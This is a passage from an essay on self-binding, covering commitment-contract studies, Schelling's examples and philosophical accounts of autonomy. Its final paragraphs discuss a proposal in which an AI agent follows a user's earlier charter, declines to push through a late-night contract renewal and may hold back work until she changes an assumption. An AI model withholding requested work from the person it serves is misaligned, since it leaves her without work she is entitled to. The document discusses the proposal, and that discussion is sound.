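The same problem occurs with saving. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people in low- and middle-income Philippine neighbourhoods a savings account with regular instalments, and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. The account greatly increased average savings, but 55 percent of those who opened one defaulted and lost money. John thinks that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems, as the woman did with her fine of 15. A penalty of that size is worse than none, because she gives in anyway and then has to pay. According to Innovations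 for Poverty Action, which ran the experiment, John's review of other commitment studies found that often more than half of the people who signed up failed to follow through.

John also found that people who better understood their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account and less likely to default. This complicates the usual prediction that people who foresee their weakness will want to bind themselves. People who only partly foresee it may sign a contract that is too weak, and those who see it clearly may decline because they know they would break any contract on offer.

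Accepting a contract may not show that a person wants to be bound. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts to 1,248 people at a gym. Some contracts penalized them for going too seldom and others for going too often, and neither kind offered any financial gain. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. No obvious self-control problem would explain both choices. These people may have misunderstood the offer, chosen carelessly or wanted to please the researchers.

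Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and showing signs of inconsistent preferences. Demand for the contracts fell when they gave people information about such inconsistency. They estimated that the offer made people worse off on average, and that paying people for each visit would have changed attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

Findings about gym attendance may not apply to drinking. MIT News quotes Schilbach as saying that his drivers' choices revealed more of a self-control problem with alcohol than he had found with exercise or smoking. The drivers also gave up money for their incentives to stay sober, so indifference can't explain their choices, though a wish to please the researchers might. To apply Carrera's check in Chennai, Schilbach would have had to offer the drivers a bonus for arriving drunk.

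## What self-binding costs, and whether it reduces agency

A commitment can also harm someone who keeps it. Suppose a smoker has arranged to forfeit a large sum if anyone sees her with a cigarette. As Schelling points out, she may later learn that she is terminally ill and might as well smoke, or that she is one of the few people tobacco doesn't harm. Someone who gave up his licence for good may need to drive in an emergency. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty was why people so seldom bind themselves.

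### Commitment and flexibility

Suppose a woman has a 0.6 chance of giving in to a temptation, and that she would lose 50 if she did. Her expected loss is 30. She could make an irreversible commitment that rules out giving in, but if her circumstances changed, she would lose 200 by being stuck with the old plan. The commitment is worth making if the chance of such a change is below 0.15, the point at which its expected loss is also 30. At a chance of 0.1, for example, its expected loss is 20, and at 0.2 it is 40.

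She could also choose a commitment that can be broken. With a fine of 60, she could pay to get out if her circumstances changed, but if the temptation proved stronger than the fine, she would give in and have to pay as well. Or she could give a friend the power to release her. Suppose he would agree to 80 percent of her justified requests, but she could also persuade him 30 percent of the time when she was merely tempted.

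| Arrangement | Expected loss if the chance of changed circumstances is 0.1 | Expected loss if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 30 | 30 |
| Commitment with no way out | 20 | 40 |
| Fine of 60 that outweighs the temptation | 6 | 12 |
| Fine of 60 that is too small | 72 | 78 |
| Friend who can release her | 13 | 17 |

Even a friend who sometimes releases the person wrongly and sometimes refuses wrongly is better here than a commitment with no way out. But Schelling saw that it is hard to design a release that the tempted person can't abuse. The law often relies on delay, for example by requiring people to give notice before they act. A delay can outlast an impulse, but it doesn't help someone in an emergency.

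*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by the economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos, models this trade-off for saving. A person chooses a savings rule before she knows how much she will need to spend. By the time she finds out, she also gives too much weight to immediate spending. Nobody else can check her needs, so a rule that allowed extra spending in emergencies would let her claim an emergency every month.

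For example, suppose she has 100 to divide between this month and the future, and each doubling of either amount is worth the same to her. In an ordinary month she gives present and future spending equal weight, and in an emergency she gives present spending twice the weight. When she plans ahead, she wants to spend 50 in an ordinary month and 66.7 in an emergency. If she gives the future only half its proper weight when the month arrives, she spends 66.7 in an ordinary month and 80 in an emergency. The amount she spends therefore doesn't distinguish overspending in an ordinary month from sensible spending in an emergency.

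A cap of 66.7 takes away no useful flexibility, because she never planned to spend more than that. A lower cap would help her in ordinary months but hurt her in emergencies. The best cap is about 52 if one month in ten is an emergency, and 60 if every second month is. Amador and his colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule takes this form, requiring a minimum amount of saving and allowing complete freedom above it.

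### Whose loss counts

These calculations all use the values the woman has when she makes the plan. When she is tempted, she may gain from giving in, judged by the values she has then, so someone has to decide which set of values counts.

Schelling explored this question with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to burn the stump with a red-hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs the men not to do it. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and afterwards he seems to bear them no grudge.

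Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors later, but he came to doubt what his thanks would prove. A man can easily say he would choose the iron when nobody is about to burn him. If the sailors told him after his recovery that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might take back his thanks, fearing that they would do it again.

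Schelling concluded that he could not tell whether staying alive was worth an hour of extreme pain. Many economists think that nobody can measure one person's pleasure against another's pain, and Schelling thought the same difficulty could arise within one person. Someone dividing a holiday budget between summer and winter can weigh both seasons fairly, but Schelling could find no impartial self to judge between the Ahab who wants to live and the Ahab who wants the pain to stop. He chose the one who wants to live, and admitted that he was taking sides.

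Schelling also distrusted his own position as a writer on the subject. He wrote only when he was awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented", even if the person who set the alarm clock seems obviously right. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't favour leaving people alone, because the sailors would also have been taking a side if they had let go.

According to Schelling, Elster observed that usually only one of the selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster suggested this difference as a basis for identifying the authentic self. The test works for the smoker who hides her cigarettes, but it seems to give the wrong answer for someone with anorexia who carefully arranges never to have food in the house. Schelling also imagined Mr Hyde obtaining a legal right to make Dr Jekyll keep a supply of the drink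 that turns him into Hyde.

The philosopher Govert den Hartogh bases the earlier self's authority on its knowledge. Verbeek reports that den Hartogh compares a past decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient has reason to follow as long as the doctor is better placed to judge. The office worker on his way home likewise has reason to trust the decision he made before he heard his friends singing. Ahab's case is harder because he can think clearly only before the iron touches him, when he doesn't yet know how much it will hurt. By the time he knows exactly how much it hurts, he can't think about anything else.

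Verbeek agrees that a past decision often has authority for this reason but denies that this is the only source of that authority. He describes a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails and to Peter if it lands heads. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, although she knew no more when she made the rule than she knows now. The example shows that a decision can create a reason without being based on better judgement, but it doesn't settle which of Ahab's wishes should prevail.

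Elster later had reservations about how far self-binding extends. Spinoza compared Ulysses with kings who instruct their judges to ignore unlawful royal commands, and Elster once thought of constitutions in a similar way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdrew the comparison because people who write a constitution often want to bind others, including later generations who never agreed to it. They also tend to write it during a crisis, when they may be no calmer than the people they want to restrain.

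Elster's worry about crises applies to individuals too. Gamblers often ask for a ban after an especially bad spell, and people can make drastic vows while disgusted with themselves. Schelling suspected that tattoos appeal to young people because they are permanent. Elster's worry about binding others applies to a single person only if her later self is in some sense a different person.

### Asking others to ignore you

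A person who can't hold herself to a plan may ask someone else to overrule her. Seneca mentioned people who had learned that illness made them lose control, and who ordered others not to obey them when they were sick.

Modern law gives less support to self-binding. Schelling noted that an American who checked into a weight-loss farm could not legally bind its managers to keep her there once she asked to leave. She could agree to pay them only if they succeeded, but she could not sue them for letting her go. The law enforces promises between people, and the person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it. Someone who promises herself to stop smoking can therefore release herself whenever she wants a cigarette.

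Under a proposed "voluntary commitment contract", which the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analysed in 1982, a psychiatric patient authorizes a psychiatrist to have her committed to hospital during a future episode, even if she refuses treatment at the time. Schelling called this in some ways the epitome of self-binding, but considered incarceration an extreme method. Dresser showed that even if a contract served the patient well, it could conflict with constitutional principles that protect many other people.

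Den Hartogh's test seems to favour such a contract if the patient has had several episodes before, because she then knows what they are like and how she judges them once she has recovered. The test gives less support to another kind of advance directive that Schelling imagined. A man has a friend promise to let him die, or even to make him die, if his condition becomes gruesome enough, and to ignore him if he changes his mind. When the time comes, he pleads to live and says, correctly, that his earlier self couldn't have known what he knows now.

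Schelling also considers a patient who begs to die every night and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. Perhaps the pain is worse at night and she forgets it in the morning, or perhaps the darkness makes everything seem worse than it is. He thinks looking for her authentic self may be a mistake, because both the night self and the day self could be authentic. Whoever cares for her would then have to weigh both sets of wishes fairly, even though only one can be followed.

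The objection to enforceable vows that most appealed to him was that other people would demand them. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. If the state enforced promises people made to themselves, then employers, parole boards and spouses could require such promises in return for what they offered. Even a person who never wanted to bind herself would then be less free, because refusing would look suspicious. A right to bind oneself could therefore harm people even if everyone who used it willingly chose well.

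### Managing oneself and governing oneself

Ulysses may not be acting for himself while tied up, even if his sailors are right to keep him there. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, holds that Ulysses at the mast *manages* himself but does not *govern* himself. On his account, a person governs herself at a given moment if her action comes from her practical standpoint, the reasonably coherent set of values, plans and policies that determines where she stands. To govern herself over time, she has to do this at each relevant moment, and her plans have to connect those moments. Ulysses's plan uses the ropes to block his self-governance while the Sirens sing.

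The connections matter because a person can govern herself at every moment and still lack direction. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French. He can't rank the two, so he has adequate grounds both for his first decision to stay and for his later decision to leave. But switching breaks the connection with his earlier plan. Bratman compares keeping a plan to several generations building a cathedral, each taking up the work of the last and expecting the next to continue it.

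Temptation is a problem for his account. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to have one drink at a party, knowing that by evening she will think it better to have several. Stopping at one would mean acting against her judgement at the time, and having several would mean abandoning her plan, so it isn't clear that she governs herself over time in either case.

Bratman answers that she may also care about governing herself over time. If she cares enough, this can lead her to favour one drink again, so that she keeps to her plan and also does what she now thinks best. He accepts that other concerns will sometimes outweigh it. His account describes many successful resolutions well, but it helps only someone who still cares about governing herself when the drink is in front of her. Ulysses probably would not have cared enough once he heard the song.

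In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum deny that following an earlier decision threatens a person's autonomy. They describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and buys one at noon without thinking about it again. Some philosophers find this puzzling because her earlier self seems to be giving her orders. David Velleman and Sarah Paul reply that her decision gives her a new reason to follow through. For Paul, the reason is that breaking decisions makes it harder to rely on them later.

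Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that she would then be eating the burrito partly to protect her ability to make decisions, even though she chose it because it would taste good. Giving someone a new reason also doesn't guarantee that she acts freely. A mugger's victim has a good reason to hand over her wallet, but she doesn't do it freely.

Their own solution is that the same person made the decision and carried it out, so nobody gave her orders. A philosopher who sets up the puzzle has to treat her as one agent who can decide now what to do later, but then has to treat her as two agents to make her obedience look troubling. They also reject Bratman's criticism of the young man who switches plans. A shopper who keeps changing his mind between a red shirt and an equally good blue one is indecisive, but he judges both from a single point of view.

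This is convincing in the case of the woman who buys the burrito but, unlike her, Ulysses has changed his mind. Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept that a person who changes her mind but acts on her old decision anyway isn't acting autonomously.

They are more sympathetic to someone who avoids reopening the question. They imagine a woman who dives into a cold pool for her wedding ring and keeps repeating "must get the ring" so that she won't think about giving up. She made no plan beforehand, so this can't be an earlier self controlling a later one. She knows the cold would distort her thinking, so she avoids deliberating. A tempted person may likewise avoid reconsidering a decision she made that morning. Whether she is still acting autonomously may then depend on whether she has already changed her mind or only would if she thought about it.

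Blocking a tempting desire may not reduce a person's agency if the desire isn't really their own. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, defends this idea with the example of a man who should be writing a paper but has just bought a video game. Each day he would rather play than write, but he would rather write every day than play for thirty days and write nothing. He sensibly plans to stop playing after ten days, but on the eleventh he wants to play again.

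Andreou explains such failures as a kind of micromanagement, in which a person keeps second-guessing a good plan. Williamson agrees that habits of not reconsidering can help, because people often think better before a temptation arises than during it. But he argues that a person who makes rational plans cannot identify with a desire to the extent that it makes him abandon them. The desire then acts on him as a "foreign force", even though it is part of his psychology.

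On this view, the man loses nothing of his own when he ignores his wish to play on the eleventh day. But Williamson's argument applies only if the man's beliefs and preferences have not changed since he made the plan. So if the Sirens' song really changes what Ulysses prefers, the argument can't show that the song is a foreign force. A person who feels a strong desire may also be unable to tell whether it has changed her preferences or only distracted her from them.

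### Predicting what one will do

A person who binds herself has usually predicted that she would otherwise choose badly. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, defends predicting one's own decisions against philosophers who find it suspect because those decisions are supposed to be up to the person making them. A person predicts what she *will* do from evidence, but decides what *to* do based on the reasons for and against doing it. She can be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to marry him.

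Hieronymi imagines someone who keeps losing her resolve to take a morning walk. She pays neuroscientists to put a chip in her brain that will make her decide to walk at 7:30. One cold morning she chooses to stay on the couch, still confident that she will soon change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and she goes. Her confidence that she would decide to walk didn't stop her from deciding.

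Hieronymi thinks the trouble begins when a person predicts that she will do something she now thinks she shouldn't. Ulysses has himself tied up because he can't count on his later self to keep to the plan. He works around his own future decision almost as he would work around another person's. Hieronymi calls this disunity a "defect of agency" and an ordinary kind of weakness of will. On her view, the ropes reveal the defect but don't cause it, and they are a good response to it.

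Hieronymi also discusses the philosopher Stephen White's warning against using such predictions as an excuse. White's character Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, when telling it will make him popular. This is clearly wrong. But if he tells it now because he would otherwise reveal it when it could do much more harm, he may be making the best of his weakness. Hieronymi distinguishes the two cases by whether Pierre's reasons for his second-best plan are ones he would still accept if he could trust himself.

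This distinction applies to the woman who took 31 on Monday because she knew she would not wait for Wednesday's 100. She was making the best of her weakness if 31 was the best result she could get by Monday's standards. But if she used the impatience she expected on Tuesday as an excuse for being impatient on Monday, she was more like Pierre when he wanted to be popular.

### What each way of binding takes away

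These philosophers don't all discuss every way in which an agent can reduce its own agency, but their views imply different verdicts on each.

| View | Removing options | Adding penalties | Handing over control | Following a plan without reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | A loss while it blocks what she now stands for | No loss if she weighs the penalty and keeps to her plan | A loss while someone else overrules her | No loss if her standpoint still supports the plan |
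| Verbeek | Costs her some freedom | Costs her some freedom | Costs her some freedom | No option lost |
| Nefsky and Tenenbaum | Self-manipulation | Self-manipulation | Self-manipulation if it leaves her no choice | No loss unless she has changed her mind |
| Hieronymi | A sign that she can't rely on herself | The same sign | The same sign | No defect if she can count on her decision |

They disagree most about penalties. Suppose the woman going to the party bets a friend that she will have only one drink. Bratman would say the bet gives her a new reason to keep to her plan, so she can keep to it without going against her judgement. Nefsky and Tenenbaum would say she has manipulated the choice, because when she stops at one drink she is responding to the bet and no longer simply carrying out her decision. They allow that some people may not want to call this manipulation, since she is following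 her own best judgement throughout. Bratman seems closer to the truth about a moderate bet that she can still decide to lose, but a ruinous bet would leave her little more choice than being tied up would.

All of these views are most favorable to a plan that a person keeps without reconsidering. They are much less favorable to the drug taken by the father in Parfit's example, which also changes how he decides but destroys his ability to weigh reasons. Nefsky and Tenenbaum count hypnotizing oneself as manipulation, and the drug seems worse. Verbeek would have a person rely on a decision if she merely distrusts her later judgement, but allows causal measures such as ropes if she expects to be unable to act on her best judgement.

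Hieronymi's diagnosis doesn't fit a borrower who signs an enforceable contract only because the lender doesn't trust her, since she may be reliable. Schelling thought that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself in this way, and he mentions a textbook that lists the right to be sued among a corporation's important rights.

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (2026), Schrage proposes that people hand some control to software. He argues that an AI agent that obeys its user's latest instruction serves whichever self gave it, and suggests that the user write it a charter when she is calm. In his example, a finance chief has told the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5 percent. At eleven at night, she tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her instead of obeying or refusing. For important decisions, it could hold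 back its work until she changed an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or her standard of success.

Schrage worries that holding people strictly to their past preferences would stop them from becoming anyone new, so he lets the user revise the charter. He bases its authority on the user having written it with time to reflect and no immediate temptation, and doesn't claim that any one self is the real one. This partly answers Schelling's doubt about an impartial judge, though someone still has to decide which conditions are good ones for writing a charter. Allowing revisions also makes the software a much weaker restraint than Ulysses's crew, because a tired executive who wants the contract renewed can always find an assumption to change.
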